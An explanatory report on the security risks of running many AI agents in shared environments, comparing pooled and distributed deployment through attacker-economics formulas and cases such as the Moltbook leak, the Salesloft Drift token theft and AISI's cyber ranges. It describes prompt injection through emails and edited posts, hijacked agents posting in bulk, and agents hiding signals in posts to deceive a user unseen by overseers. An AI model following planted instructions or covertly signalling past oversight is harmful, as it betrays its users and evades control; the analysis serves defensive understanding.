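# Risks of running many capable AI agents in one shared environment

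## What agents share, and the four risks that follow

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. People and companies now run millions of agents, many of which use the same platforms and software and have the same administrators. A shared environment is any layer that many agents have in common, such as a platform, a password store or a data center, and the agents in it form a pool. In distributed deployment, agents run in many separate environments with different operators. Which arrangement is safer depends partly on which risks are of most concern. Pooling carries several distinct risks, and a measure that reduces one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

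### What an agent holds

While a chatbot can help someone draft an email, an agent can receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it, as in an example from ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in.

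An agent needs permissions to act and a way to prove that it has them. The proof is usually a credential, a secret such as an access token that lets its holder act as a given agent or user. Someone who takes over an agent therefore gets working access to whatever the agent can reach, unlike someone who copies a customer database and must still find a use for the records.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, illustrates the difference with a scenario. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, rewrites contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

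The attacker may not need to steal anything, because an agent, unlike a database, can follow instructions in the data it reads. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that data. For instance, a phishing email could persuade an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

### The layers

Agents can be together at one layer and apart at another, so "the same environment" means little until one names the layer.

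The *model* is the least visible thing that agents share. Two firms that have never dealt with each other may build customer-service agents on the same model. A sentence that tricks one agent into ignoring its instructions then has a good chance of tricking the other. A population of systems built on the same model or component is called a monoculture.

A *credential store* holds the keys that agents use to log in to other services. If ten agents share one key to the payroll system, a thief who gets it from the worst-protected agent can act as any of the ten. The Australian Signals Directorate lists sharing keys and leaving them unchanged among the habits that make theft easy.

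Agents also share *tools and package repositories*, public libraries of code that software downloads. Some agents load new packages while they run, so a tampered package can reach every agent that requests it. Attackers also publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

*Message channels* include any channel through which one agent affects another. Reid and colleagues count each of these as a link, so two agents that edit the same calendar are linked. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, likewise includes agents that interact only by changing a shared environment. He imagines two agents that hide signals in innocent-looking posts on a message board and use them to deceive a human user without an overseer noticing.

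The *computing site* is the cluster or data centre where the agents run. A long power cut there stops all of them, whatever models they use.

The last thing the agents share is an *administrator*, the person or company with the power to read, change or stop them. One example is Meta, which runs the personal agent Muse. According to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that a future version of Muse will prevent even Meta from viewing users' content. This suggests that Meta can view at least some of it today.

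Muse also shows that agents can be separated at one layer and still share another. Meta told reporters that the agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from others on the same hardware, which contains both the agent and its user's data. If the isolation works, a break-in at one virtual machine affects only one user, but a single company still administers all the machines.

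### Four risks

A *single target* is one place whose compromise gives an attacker control of, or power to stop, many agents. Credential stores and administrator accounts are the obvious candidates. What matters is the blast radius, everything that one compromise or fault can reach. Two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, build the term into a formula that they adapt from the way banks estimate losses on loans:

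expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

Pooling mostly enlarges the last factor. Good guards shrink the first, and nothing in the formula settles which effect wins.

A *shared vulnerability* is a flaw present in many agents at once, wherever they run. An attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly, and a bad update can trigger it without an attacker. The result is correlated failure, meaning that agents fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Lenders and insurers assume that most losses are independent and average out over a large enough portfolio. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, this averaging stops working for a fleet of agents built on the same AI model. The shared part of the risk puts a floor under the worst losses, and adding agents does not lower it. Their numbers are illustrative, so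 the result shows how the risk behaves but gives little indication of how large it is.

*Contagion* is the spread of a compromise or bad behaviour from one agent to another. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker enters through a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them. Each agent's failure brings about the next. A shared vulnerability can also make many agents fail in a short time, but in that case a common cause affects each agent separately. Cutting the links between agents therefore stops contagion but doesn't fix a common flaw. Using a mix of models reduces the number of agents that share a flaw, and it may also slow contagion, since an attack that works on one model may not work on another.

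*Concentrated control* is the power of one person, company or government to direct, alter or switch off a whole pool of agents using authority it already has, so it requires no break-in or flaw. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, points out that handing shopping over to the agent gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Better security does not address this risk and may entrench it, because it keeps out everyone except the controller.

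Running many agents together carries risks beyond these four. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 taxonomy, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, starts from miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which can arise even when nobody has attacked the agents.

### Being in one place and being alike

People often treat a pool and a monoculture as the same thing. They can occur separately, and the two expose agents to different risks.

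| | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| **Same place** | One break-in can reach every agent, and so can one flaw in the model. *A firm runs a thousand copies of one support agent in a single cloud account.* | One break-in can still reach every agent, but a trick that fools one model may fail on the next. *A marketplace hosts agents that many firms have built on different models.* |
| **Different places** | No single break-in reaches every agent, but one trick may work on all of them. *Hospitals in several countries each run their own copy of the same model.* | A break-in or a flaw tends to stay where it began, unless the agents share something else. *Unconnected firms run unlike agents on their own machines.* |

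*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for regulators. It lists correlated behaviour among agents with similar models and training data as one systemic risk, and the dependence of critical functions on a few cloud and model providers as another.

Real deployments don't fit the table neatly. The hospitals in the lower left cell must be using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. With a closed model, every agent sends its requests to the developer's own service, so even agents in a hundred different offices share that service. Using different models also protects less than the right-hand column might suggest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover agents, points to "universal" jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards)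 and to flaws in protocols that nearly all agents use. The table also doesn't show which agents are in contact. Agents in different places can infect one another if they exchange messages, while agents in the same place may have no contact at all.

An example with invented figures shows how sharing an environment can concentrate losses in rare years. There are 1,000 agents, and every environment has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year. If all the agents share one environment and a break-in reaches all of them, the attacker gets all 1,000 in about one year out of 100 and none in the other years. If each agent has its own environment and the break-ins are independent, the attacker gets about ten agents in a typical year and rarely more than twenty. The average is ten agents a year in both cases.

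Changing the assumptions one at a time gives different results. If guards cut the pool's yearly chance of a break-in to 0.1 per cent, its average loss falls to one agent a year, far below that of the scattered agents. Internal walls could instead limit each break-in to fifty agents. But if the scattered agents share a flaw that an attacker can exploit everywhere in the same week, they fall together much as the pool would, and they have no common guard to prevent it.

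### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually protect three things, and pooling affects each differently. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the software. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

A shared pool of agents makes secrets easier to steal because it holds in one place what a thief would otherwise have to collect piece by piece. Agent systems hold users' prompts, an organisation's documents and the keys to other services, and the Australian Signals Directorate calls this accumulation "an attractive target for malicious actors". Spreading agents across sites helps if each site keeps only its own users' data, but if the sites all hold copies of the same data, each extra copy is another place it can leak from.

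Sharing can both harm and protect integrity. A tampered package or a false entry in a shared record misleads every agent that relies on it, but one shared copy is much easier to inspect and repair than several hundred separate ones.

Availability is the clearest reason to spread out across sites, since an outage at one leaves the others running. The benefit shrinks if all the sites call the same model provider. Trout and colleagues observe that model providers do not yet have the big cloud companies' proven record of low downtime.

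A single fault can also affect all three in turn. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in which each step is an ordinary kind of fault. A small error in the software that coordinates a group of agents causes them to keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the traffic strains the system, reducing availability. Some agents then produce made-up results that others accept as true, which damages integrity. In this degraded state, one agent picks up a malicious tool, which compromises another agent and gives access to sensitive documents, threatening confidentiality.

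### How many agents already share a platform

CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. About a quarter of them use the agent daily, Osmonbekov reports, which would be about 2.5 million people. They use it most often for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. The payment company Stripe processes the purchases, and in the first week Meta had to ask it to raise credit limits because volumes had exceeded all expectations. The strain came from millions of agents using one supplier at once, without any attack.

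According to a figure cited by Trout and colleagues, over 80 per cent of business deployments depend on three model providers. This overstates how alike the agents are, because a provider may offer several models and customers adapt them in different ways.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but seldom connected them by design. The agents interacted by accident, through documents, calendars and code that several of them could edit. Deliberate connections may become more common, as Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard that would let people's personal agents deal directly with the agents of businesses.

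### Four views and two questions

People hold four competing views on how to handle these risks. Some see a pool of agents mainly as a single attractive target that attackers will spend more to break into as it grows. Defenders of pooling reply that one well-guarded environment is safer than many weak ones, because most operators cannot afford good security of their own. Advocates of distributed deployment want to spread agents across many operators so that no single failure affects them all. A fourth group thinks the main danger is whoever legitimately controls the environment, rather than an outside attacker.

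The dispute over control is partly about values, specifically how much power anyone should have. Much of the rest depends on two factual questions. The first is whether separated agents fail independently. If they share models, packages and providers, spreading them out adds less safety than the number of sites suggests. The second is how far trouble spreads among agents that share an environment. A pool is much less valuable to an attacker if a break-in stops at the first few agents than if it reaches them all.

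## The view that a pool of agents is a single attractive target

The argument that pooling invites attack is about what an attacker has to spend and what the attacker stands to gain. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The prize grows with the number of agents in the pool.
2. Part of the cost of an attack is fixed. Finding a way in takes about the same work whether it leads to ten agents or ten thousand.
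3. An attacker can put captured agents to work.
4. Therefore pooling draws stronger attackers, and draws them earlier.

A large database of credit card numbers is tempting for the same two reasons, its size and the fixed cost of breaking in. The third premise applies only to agents. A captured agent can still act, so an attacker who captures many of them can also put them to work. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes how one operator could make hijacked agents post and reply in bulk until a claim seems to have wide support.

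Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make an agent worth hijacking: access to private data, contact with untrusted content from the internet, and a way to send information out. Fortune (2026) explains that a single malicious prompt could make an agent with all three leak private data, empty a cryptocurrency wallet or spread malware without its owner noticing.

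### When an attack pays

For an attacker who cares only about money, the argument comes down to one inequality. An attack pays when

p × n × v > c

where p is the chance of success, n is the number of agents that a success captures, v is what one captured agent is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attack.

Suppose that p is 0.1, v is $2,000 and c is $50,000, all invented figures. Each agent in the pool then adds 0.1 × $2,000 = $200 to the expected return, so the attack breaks even at 250 agents. A pool of 100 would bring in $20,000 on average, which is less than the attack costs, so a thief seeking profit would not attack it. A pool of 1,000 would bring in $200,000 on average, four times the cost.

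The left-hand side of the inequality is also the most that an attacker could sensibly spend. For a pool of 10,000 agents it is $2 million, which might pay for a team of specialists for months, and the extra money probably also raises the chance of success. A larger pool should therefore draw stronger attackers. It should also draw them earlier, because a growing platform passes the break-even point of 250 agents long before most single operators do, and an operator with a dozen agents may never reach it. If c falls to $5,000, the break-even point falls to 25 agents, which a growing platform reaches even sooner.

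The formula holds p and c constant as n grows, but the owner of a large pool can afford better security, an advantage that supporters of pooling rely on. It also assumes that one successful attack captures every agent. Because it counts only money, it is of little use for assessing an attacker who wants to stop the agents rather than use them.

### Scattered agents with the same flaw

If the agents are instead spread out, one to each operator, but all remain open to the same exploit, the attacker still spends $50,000 to develop it. Finding each operator and delivering the attack costs perhaps another $50. Each attempt brings in $200 on average, which leaves $150 towards the fixed cost, so the attack becomes profitable at 334 attempts, including those that fail.

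Scattering the agents has therefore raised the threshold from 250 to 334, which is little protection against someone who can reach thousands of operators over the internet. What matters is m, the cost of each extra victim. The number of victims needed to cover the cost is c ÷ (p × v − m), and it rises steeply as m approaches $200:

| Cost of each extra victim | Victims needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|
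| $0 (all agents in one pool) | 250 |
| $50 | 334 |
| $100 | 500 |
| $150 | 1,000 |
| $190 | 5,000 |
| $200 or more | No number is enough |

An attacker who must rebuild the exploit for each operator spends about $50,000 per attempt for an expected return of $200, so the attack is never profitable. Spreading agents across operators gives little protection unless the attacker must rebuild the exploit each time, or at least adapt it at a cost close to what a victim is worth.

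A cautious criminal might even prefer the scattered agents. An attacker who targets the pool makes one attempt and loses $50,000 nine times out of ten. Against 334 separate operators, if each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, the attacker succeeds about 33 times, give or take five or six, so the income is much steadier.

### Moltbook

In early 2026, Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, reached over 1.5 million registered accounts within about two weeks. Humans could watch the agents debate consciousness and write about parody lobster religions. According to Tran, many of the accounts belonged to personal agents that also did errands for their owners, such as sorting email and managing calendars.

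*Hacking Moltbook* is a first-hand account by researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, who examined Moltbook by browsing it as ordinary users would. Within minutes they found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Moltbook kept its data with a service called Supabase, whose customers can safely publish such a key if they also set rules for which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set these rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

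The database held about 1.5 million agent tokens, any of which would have let an attacker post and send messages as that agent. It also held some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In a few of these conversations, agents had shared keys to OpenAI's services in plain text, so a leak at Moltbook also exposed accounts elsewhere.

Write access to the database was arguably worse than read access. Moltbook's agents read one another's posts, so anyone with the key could have given them instructions by rewriting a popular post. Wiz was able to edit a live post even after a first repair had hidden the most sensitive records. The maintainer made the repairs in several rounds, finishing a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

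Before the leak came to light, Willison had noticed another route through the instructions for joining Moltbook, which had each agent fetch a file from the site every four hours or so and follow the instructions in it. He hoped that nobody would compromise the site. Wiz reports control of the database, not of that file, but an attacker who gained control of the file could have sent instructions to every agent that kept to the schedule.

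The figure of 1.5 million agents overstates the prize. Only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a short script, and humans could post while posing as agents. Someone with 88 agents probably has one inbox and one bank account, so the number of owners is a better value for n in the formula. With the invented figures used earlier, this change cuts the expected return from $300 million to $3.4 million. Each capture was probably worth less too, because a Moltbook token opened only the agent's account on Moltbook. To reach the owner's email, an attacker would have had to plant instructions and hope that the agent followed them.

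Neither Wiz nor Tran reports any mass abuse of the tokens, but Wiz warns that the open write access "raises questions about the integrity of all platform content" during the exposure. Moltbook still attracted attackers quickly. Tran cites an assessment that counted 506 prompt injections in the site's first 72 hours, and researchers traced most of the activity they saw to a single malicious actor. The examples were fairly mild, such as instructions to upvote posts or follow accounts. These attacks fit the prediction that a large pool draws attackers early, but they take almost no effort, so they could be worthwhile even without a large prize.

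### Carelessness or pooling

One objection is that Moltbook was carelessly built, and careless sites leak whatever their size. Its founder said publicly that he had written none of the code himself and had left it to AI. Wiz traces the exposure to one configuration setting, and has repeatedly found exposed keys in software built this way. If that fully explains the exposure, the lesson is to switch on the access rules, and pooling agents had little to do with it.

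The objection explains why the break-in was so easy, but it doesn't explain why so many agents were affected. In the formula, carelessness raises p and lowers c, while pooling raises n. If each owner had run a separate site with the same mistake, one exposed key would have given access to 88 agents on average instead of all of them. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since a platform that gains 1.5 million accounts in two weeks has had little time to build proper defences.

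A defender of the objection could answer that 17,000 hastily built sites would have contained many such mistakes, most of which nobody would have looked for. Moltbook's fame brought in Wiz, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently. A single fix then protected everyone. So the Moltbook case doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to pooling. Because c was close to zero, it also provides no evidence that attackers spread a large fixed cost over many victims. That evidence would have to come from a pool that took some effort to break into.

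### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and generate sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, advertises more than 5,000 customers across its products. Many companies that use Drift connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program act inside another without a password. Drift is simpler than an agent that can run code or shop, but its store of tokens is the kind of target the argument is about.

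According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing software, from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, then got into the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the customers' tokens.

Using the tokens took less time. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that over 700 organisations were potentially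 affected and that the attacker had automated the theft with a Python program.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that, besides the Salesforce tokens, the attacker took valid tokens for hundreds of other online services that customers could link to Salesloft, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google confirmed that the attacker had used some of the tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

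This is much better evidence than Moltbook for the claim about fixed costs. The attacker prepared for months, then robbed hundreds of organisations in eleven days with the same program. If the preparation had cost $50,000, the figure invented earlier, that would be about $71 for each of 700 organisations. The victims had little in common apart from Drift. Each kept its data in its own Salesforce account, and the attacker used no flaw in Salesforce itself, but Drift kept the keys to those accounts together.

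The evidence that attackers use captured agents to do work for them is weaker. The attacker used Drift's tokens directly, and none of these accounts describes anyone giving orders to the chatbot. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the attacker mainly wanted to collect more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to the data company Snowflake, any of which could give access to the next victim's systems. The captured access therefore helped the attacker gain more access, although a person using a script, rather than the chatbot, did the work.

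Carelessness may also have played a part. In September 2025 CyberScoop, a security news site, noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why customers' tokens were in that cloud environment. Salesloft later replaced secrets found in its code and cut privileges to the lowest level each job needed, which suggests that some of its earlier security practices were lax. But the company did some things right. Mandiant confirmed that Drift was technically separate from the main Salesloft platform, where it found only limited reconnaissance. The attacker also worked on the company for months, unlike one who finds a poorly secured system by chance. Nobody has published why the attacker chose Salesloft, or whether the number of customers influenced that choice.

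### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Iran, by contrast, explained its choice of target. On 1 March 2026, in retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire (404 Media, *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*). The fire department then cut the power, including the generators.

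Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. AWS had planned for failures, but not on this scale. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted in Chan (2026), *Iran's revenge*, says that losing one data centre should matter little because others in its zone take over, but that losing several could leave too little capacity for the work. Customers reported outages in two of the three Emirati zones on the first day.

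*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of the usual backup arrangements to simultaneous damage at several sites. Iran struck Bahrain again at the start of April, and News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the country's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the facility. That month a second zone failed and the whole Bahrain region went offline. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the site's central infrastructure with missiles, but that AWS's status page did not confirm this.

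Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS gave up in September on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military. In April the Guards also described the attacks as retaliation for the killing of Iranians, in a statement quoted in IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*.

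The US military does use AWS, and Kahn notes that it runs Anthropic's model Claude there for some intelligence functions. It is unknown whether the strikes affected any of that work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two analysts at the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran could tell whether the US or Israel ran military work in the buildings, since cloud companies publish neither their customer lists nor where each customer's work runs. The analysts suggest that Iran may also have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

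This points to a risk of sharing that the formula leaves out. Each tenant is exposed to the enemies of all the others, and an attacker who cannot tell the tenants apart may hit them all. Customers of a delivery app lost service partly because the app's cloud company also works for the Pentagon. A shared site for AI agents could have the same problem if some of its agents did military or intelligence work.

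The strikes fit the argument less well in other respects. Iran captured nothing, so the case has no bearing on whether attackers can put captured agents to work. It does bear on whether a larger target takes more effort to attack, because disabling a data centre's cooling or power stops everything inside, however much that is. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how exposed the cooling equipment is. Iran may have cared more about who owned the buildings than about how much they held. RUSI's analysts observe that hitting any data centre with a foreign partner would arguably have scared investors just as well. An American-owned one was also attractive because big US technology companies drive the American stock market.

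### Whether size draws attackers

Winter-Levy thinks that physical attacks on data centres will become more common as AI becomes more significant. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm rivals. These forecasts are reasonable, but the three cases can't confirm them.

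All three cases came to notice because somebody broke into or bombed a large shared system. Large pools that attackers ignored don't make the news, and neither do most small operators who lose a handful of credentials. The Salesloft case supports the claim that a difficult break-in can be worth the effort because it reaches hundreds of victims, and all three cases support the claim that a single failure can affect very many users at once. Neither claim establishes that an agent is more likely to be attacked because it shares a pool with many others. Settling that would require attack rates per agent for pools of different sizes, adjusted for how well each operator guards its systems.

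## The view that one guarded environment is safer than many

Defenders have fixed costs too. A week has 168 hours, so keeping someone on watch around the clock takes about five full-time staff, whether they watch ten agents or ten thousand. An operator with a dozen agents will not hire five people to watch them. The owner of a large pool can afford to, and the case for concentration starts from that difference.

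Suppose 1,000 operators each run ten agents and spend $1,000 a year on security, which buys perhaps a day of a specialist's time. If they pooled their agents and budgets, one team would have $1 million a year to defend one system, enough to pay for round-the-clock monitoring. The operators would also need to find only one good team instead of 1,000 competent people.

One system is also easier to watch. An intruder who tries the same trick once on each of the 1,000 operators leaves one odd entry in each operator's log, and nobody is likely to notice it. In a pool, all 1,000 entries are in the same log, where they stand out.

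When agents run in many separate environments, each operator must learn of a flaw and install the fix, and the slowest may take months. In a shared environment, one repair protects every agent, as it did on Moltbook. Revoking keys in one place can also cut a thief off from hundreds of victims at once, as it eventually did with Drift. If agents start doing damage without an intruder, the operator can stop them all from one place.

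Separate operators also differ in how careful they are, and an attacker who can try all of them may only need to breach the least careful one. A shared environment has one standard of security, but that standard can be low, as Moltbook's was. The argument for putting agents in one environment therefore applies only if its owner spends the money to guard it.

### Leaks and outages

Some secrets have to be at every site that runs the agents, such as the parameters of a closed model or a key that all the agents use. If each of n sites independently leaks the secret with chance p in a year, all of them keep it with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

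1 − (1 − p)^n

which rises with every extra copy. Outages work the other way. Users lose the service altogether only if all n sites fail together, and if the failures are independent, the chance of that is p^n.

The table below uses invented figures. An ordinary site has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year and the same chance of going down. A single site that holds everything attracts more determined attackers, so it has a 5 per cent chance of each.

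| Arrangement | Chance that the secret leaks | Chance that every site goes down |
|---|---|---|
| One site, attacked harder | 5% | 5% |
| Two ordinary sites | 4% | 0.04% |
| Three ordinary sites | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Five ordinary sites | 9.6% | about 1 in 300 million |
| Ten ordinary sites | 18.3% | effectively zero |

Ten copies at ordinary sites are more than three times as likely to leak the secret as the single site. The single site could be nine times as easy to break into as an ordinary one and still be slightly less likely to leak than ten ordinary sites. But it does worse on outages than every other arrangement, and two ordinary sites do better than it on both leaks and outages. These figures are therefore a better argument against having many copies than for having only one.

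The formula treats a leak anywhere as a total loss. This is right for a model's parameters, since a thief needs only one copy, but not for data divided among the sites. If each of the ten sites holds only its own users' email, the chance that at least one site leaks in a given year is about 18 per cent, but usually only a tenth of the users are affected. Each user's email has a 2 per cent chance of leaking per year, compared with 5 per cent if one site holds everyone's email. The single site therefore protects private data better only if it is safer than an ordinary site, which is much harder than being safer than all ten together.

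If the ten sites fail independently, the chance of a leak from at least one of them is 18 per cent, and the chance of losing all ten is almost nothing. If they share a flaw, so that either all ten fail or none does, both chances are 2 per cent. But a flaw that opens ten sites would probably attract more attackers than one that opens a single site, so the chance might be higher than 2 per cent.

### One development project or several

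Some of these arguments also appear in a debate about who should develop advanced AI. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note published by Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do nearly all the economically useful work people do. They lean tentatively against a merger because it would concentrate power, but they analyse security separately.

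Supporters of this view expect a single project to have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one of several projects, and probably access to the government's best protection. If nothing else changed, they would expect its model weights (the models' parameters) to be harder to steal.

However, a more valuable project could attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, before it had finished building its defences. Part of the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker could try to get in, also grows with size. Merging ten projects might replace ten security systems with one, but the employees and buildings would remain, and an attacker could target any of them. If the merged project grew well beyond the combined size of the old ones, it could have a larger attack surface than they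 did. Separate projects could also have strong security, because a government could supply or require it and research could make it cheaper.

Hadshar and Davidson can't tell which effects would be larger, but they think the answer depends partly on who is trying to steal the weights. Stronger security would probably reduce the number of groups able to steal them. China is among the most capable of these groups, and a single project would give it an even stronger motive, so a merger would be more likely to keep the weights from less capable groups than from China. Something similar is probably true of pools of agents, whose guards may stop ordinary criminals long before they can stop a state.

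One reader of the note replied that several projects would never be nearly as secure as one, because together they would be only as secure as the weakest. The leak formula supports much of this. If nine careful sites each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of leaking the shared secret, and one careless site has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one will leak in a year is 27 per cent. Making the nine careful sites perfect would lower that only to 20 per cent, whereas closing the careless one would lower it to under 9 per cent.

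The same reader thought that more projects would mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. This is less clear, because a merged project may employ nearly as many people as the separate ones did, and each may have access to more secrets.

The note is about development projects, and only part of its reasoning applies to agents at work. The prediction of earlier and stronger attacks does apply, because a larger prize of any kind attracts them. The weakest-link reply applies less well. Model weights are one secret, but a pool of agents mostly holds many smaller secrets that belong to different people, so a careless operator who runs agents separately exposes mainly its own users. The reply applies more strongly where separate operators share a key or hold copies of the same data.

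Pooling agents in one environment also does little to reduce the risk of prompt injection, because the emails, web pages and files they read can carry injections wherever the agents run. Governments are unlikely to lend their best protection to a platform for shopping agents, though they could set minimum standards for platforms of every size.

A single project can still be spread across several sites. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists easier protection of model weights among the benefits of a monopoly on AGI development, but its design would spread the data centres across the member countries, with half of them in the United States. The design would also encrypt the weights and give each founding country a part. The author has since become more hesitant about such a project, for reasons unrelated to security.

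One way to divide a secret, suggested in the proposal, is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits it into parts so that nobody can rebuild it from fewer than a chosen number of them. Suppose ten ordinary sites hold one part each and a thief needs three. The chance that at least three sites leak in a year is about 0.09 per cent, far below the 5 per cent for the single site, and the owner can still rebuild the secret with seven sites down. But this protects a secret only in storage. A model normally has to be whole where it runs, and an agent needs a working key when it logs in, so an intruder present at either time can bypass the split.

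### Whether defence keeps pace with the prize

In the formula used earlier, an attack pays when p × n × v, the expected return, exceeds its cost c. Suppose that the owner of a pool spends d dollars on defence for each agent and that each of those dollars adds k dollars to the cost of an attack. The cost is then k × d × n. Since n is now on both sides it cancels, and the attack pays only when

p × v > k × d

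A pool that keeps spending in proportion to its size therefore doesn't become a more profitable target as it grows. In the earlier example, each agent was worth $200 to the attacker on average. If the owner spends $100 per agent, as in the pool of 10,000 agents above, each dollar of defence has to cost the attacker at least two dollars for an attack not to be profitable. Good defence also makes attacks less profitable by lowering p. However, k falls whenever attacks become cheaper, and the same spending then protects the pool less.

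AI is making some cyberattacks easier to carry out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. However, AISI has described its ranges of that period as small, undefended networks where the attacker had already gained entry.

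By December two models had beaten a much harder test network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review. The models started with access to the network but no login details for the company's research systems, and their task was to gain administrative control of those systems.

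EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

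Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that would normally restrict such work, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the network's software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was on duty to respond to an intrusion.

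The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on, so the results may overstate or understate what the models could do on a real organisation's network. AISI adds that a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results. Zorz reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

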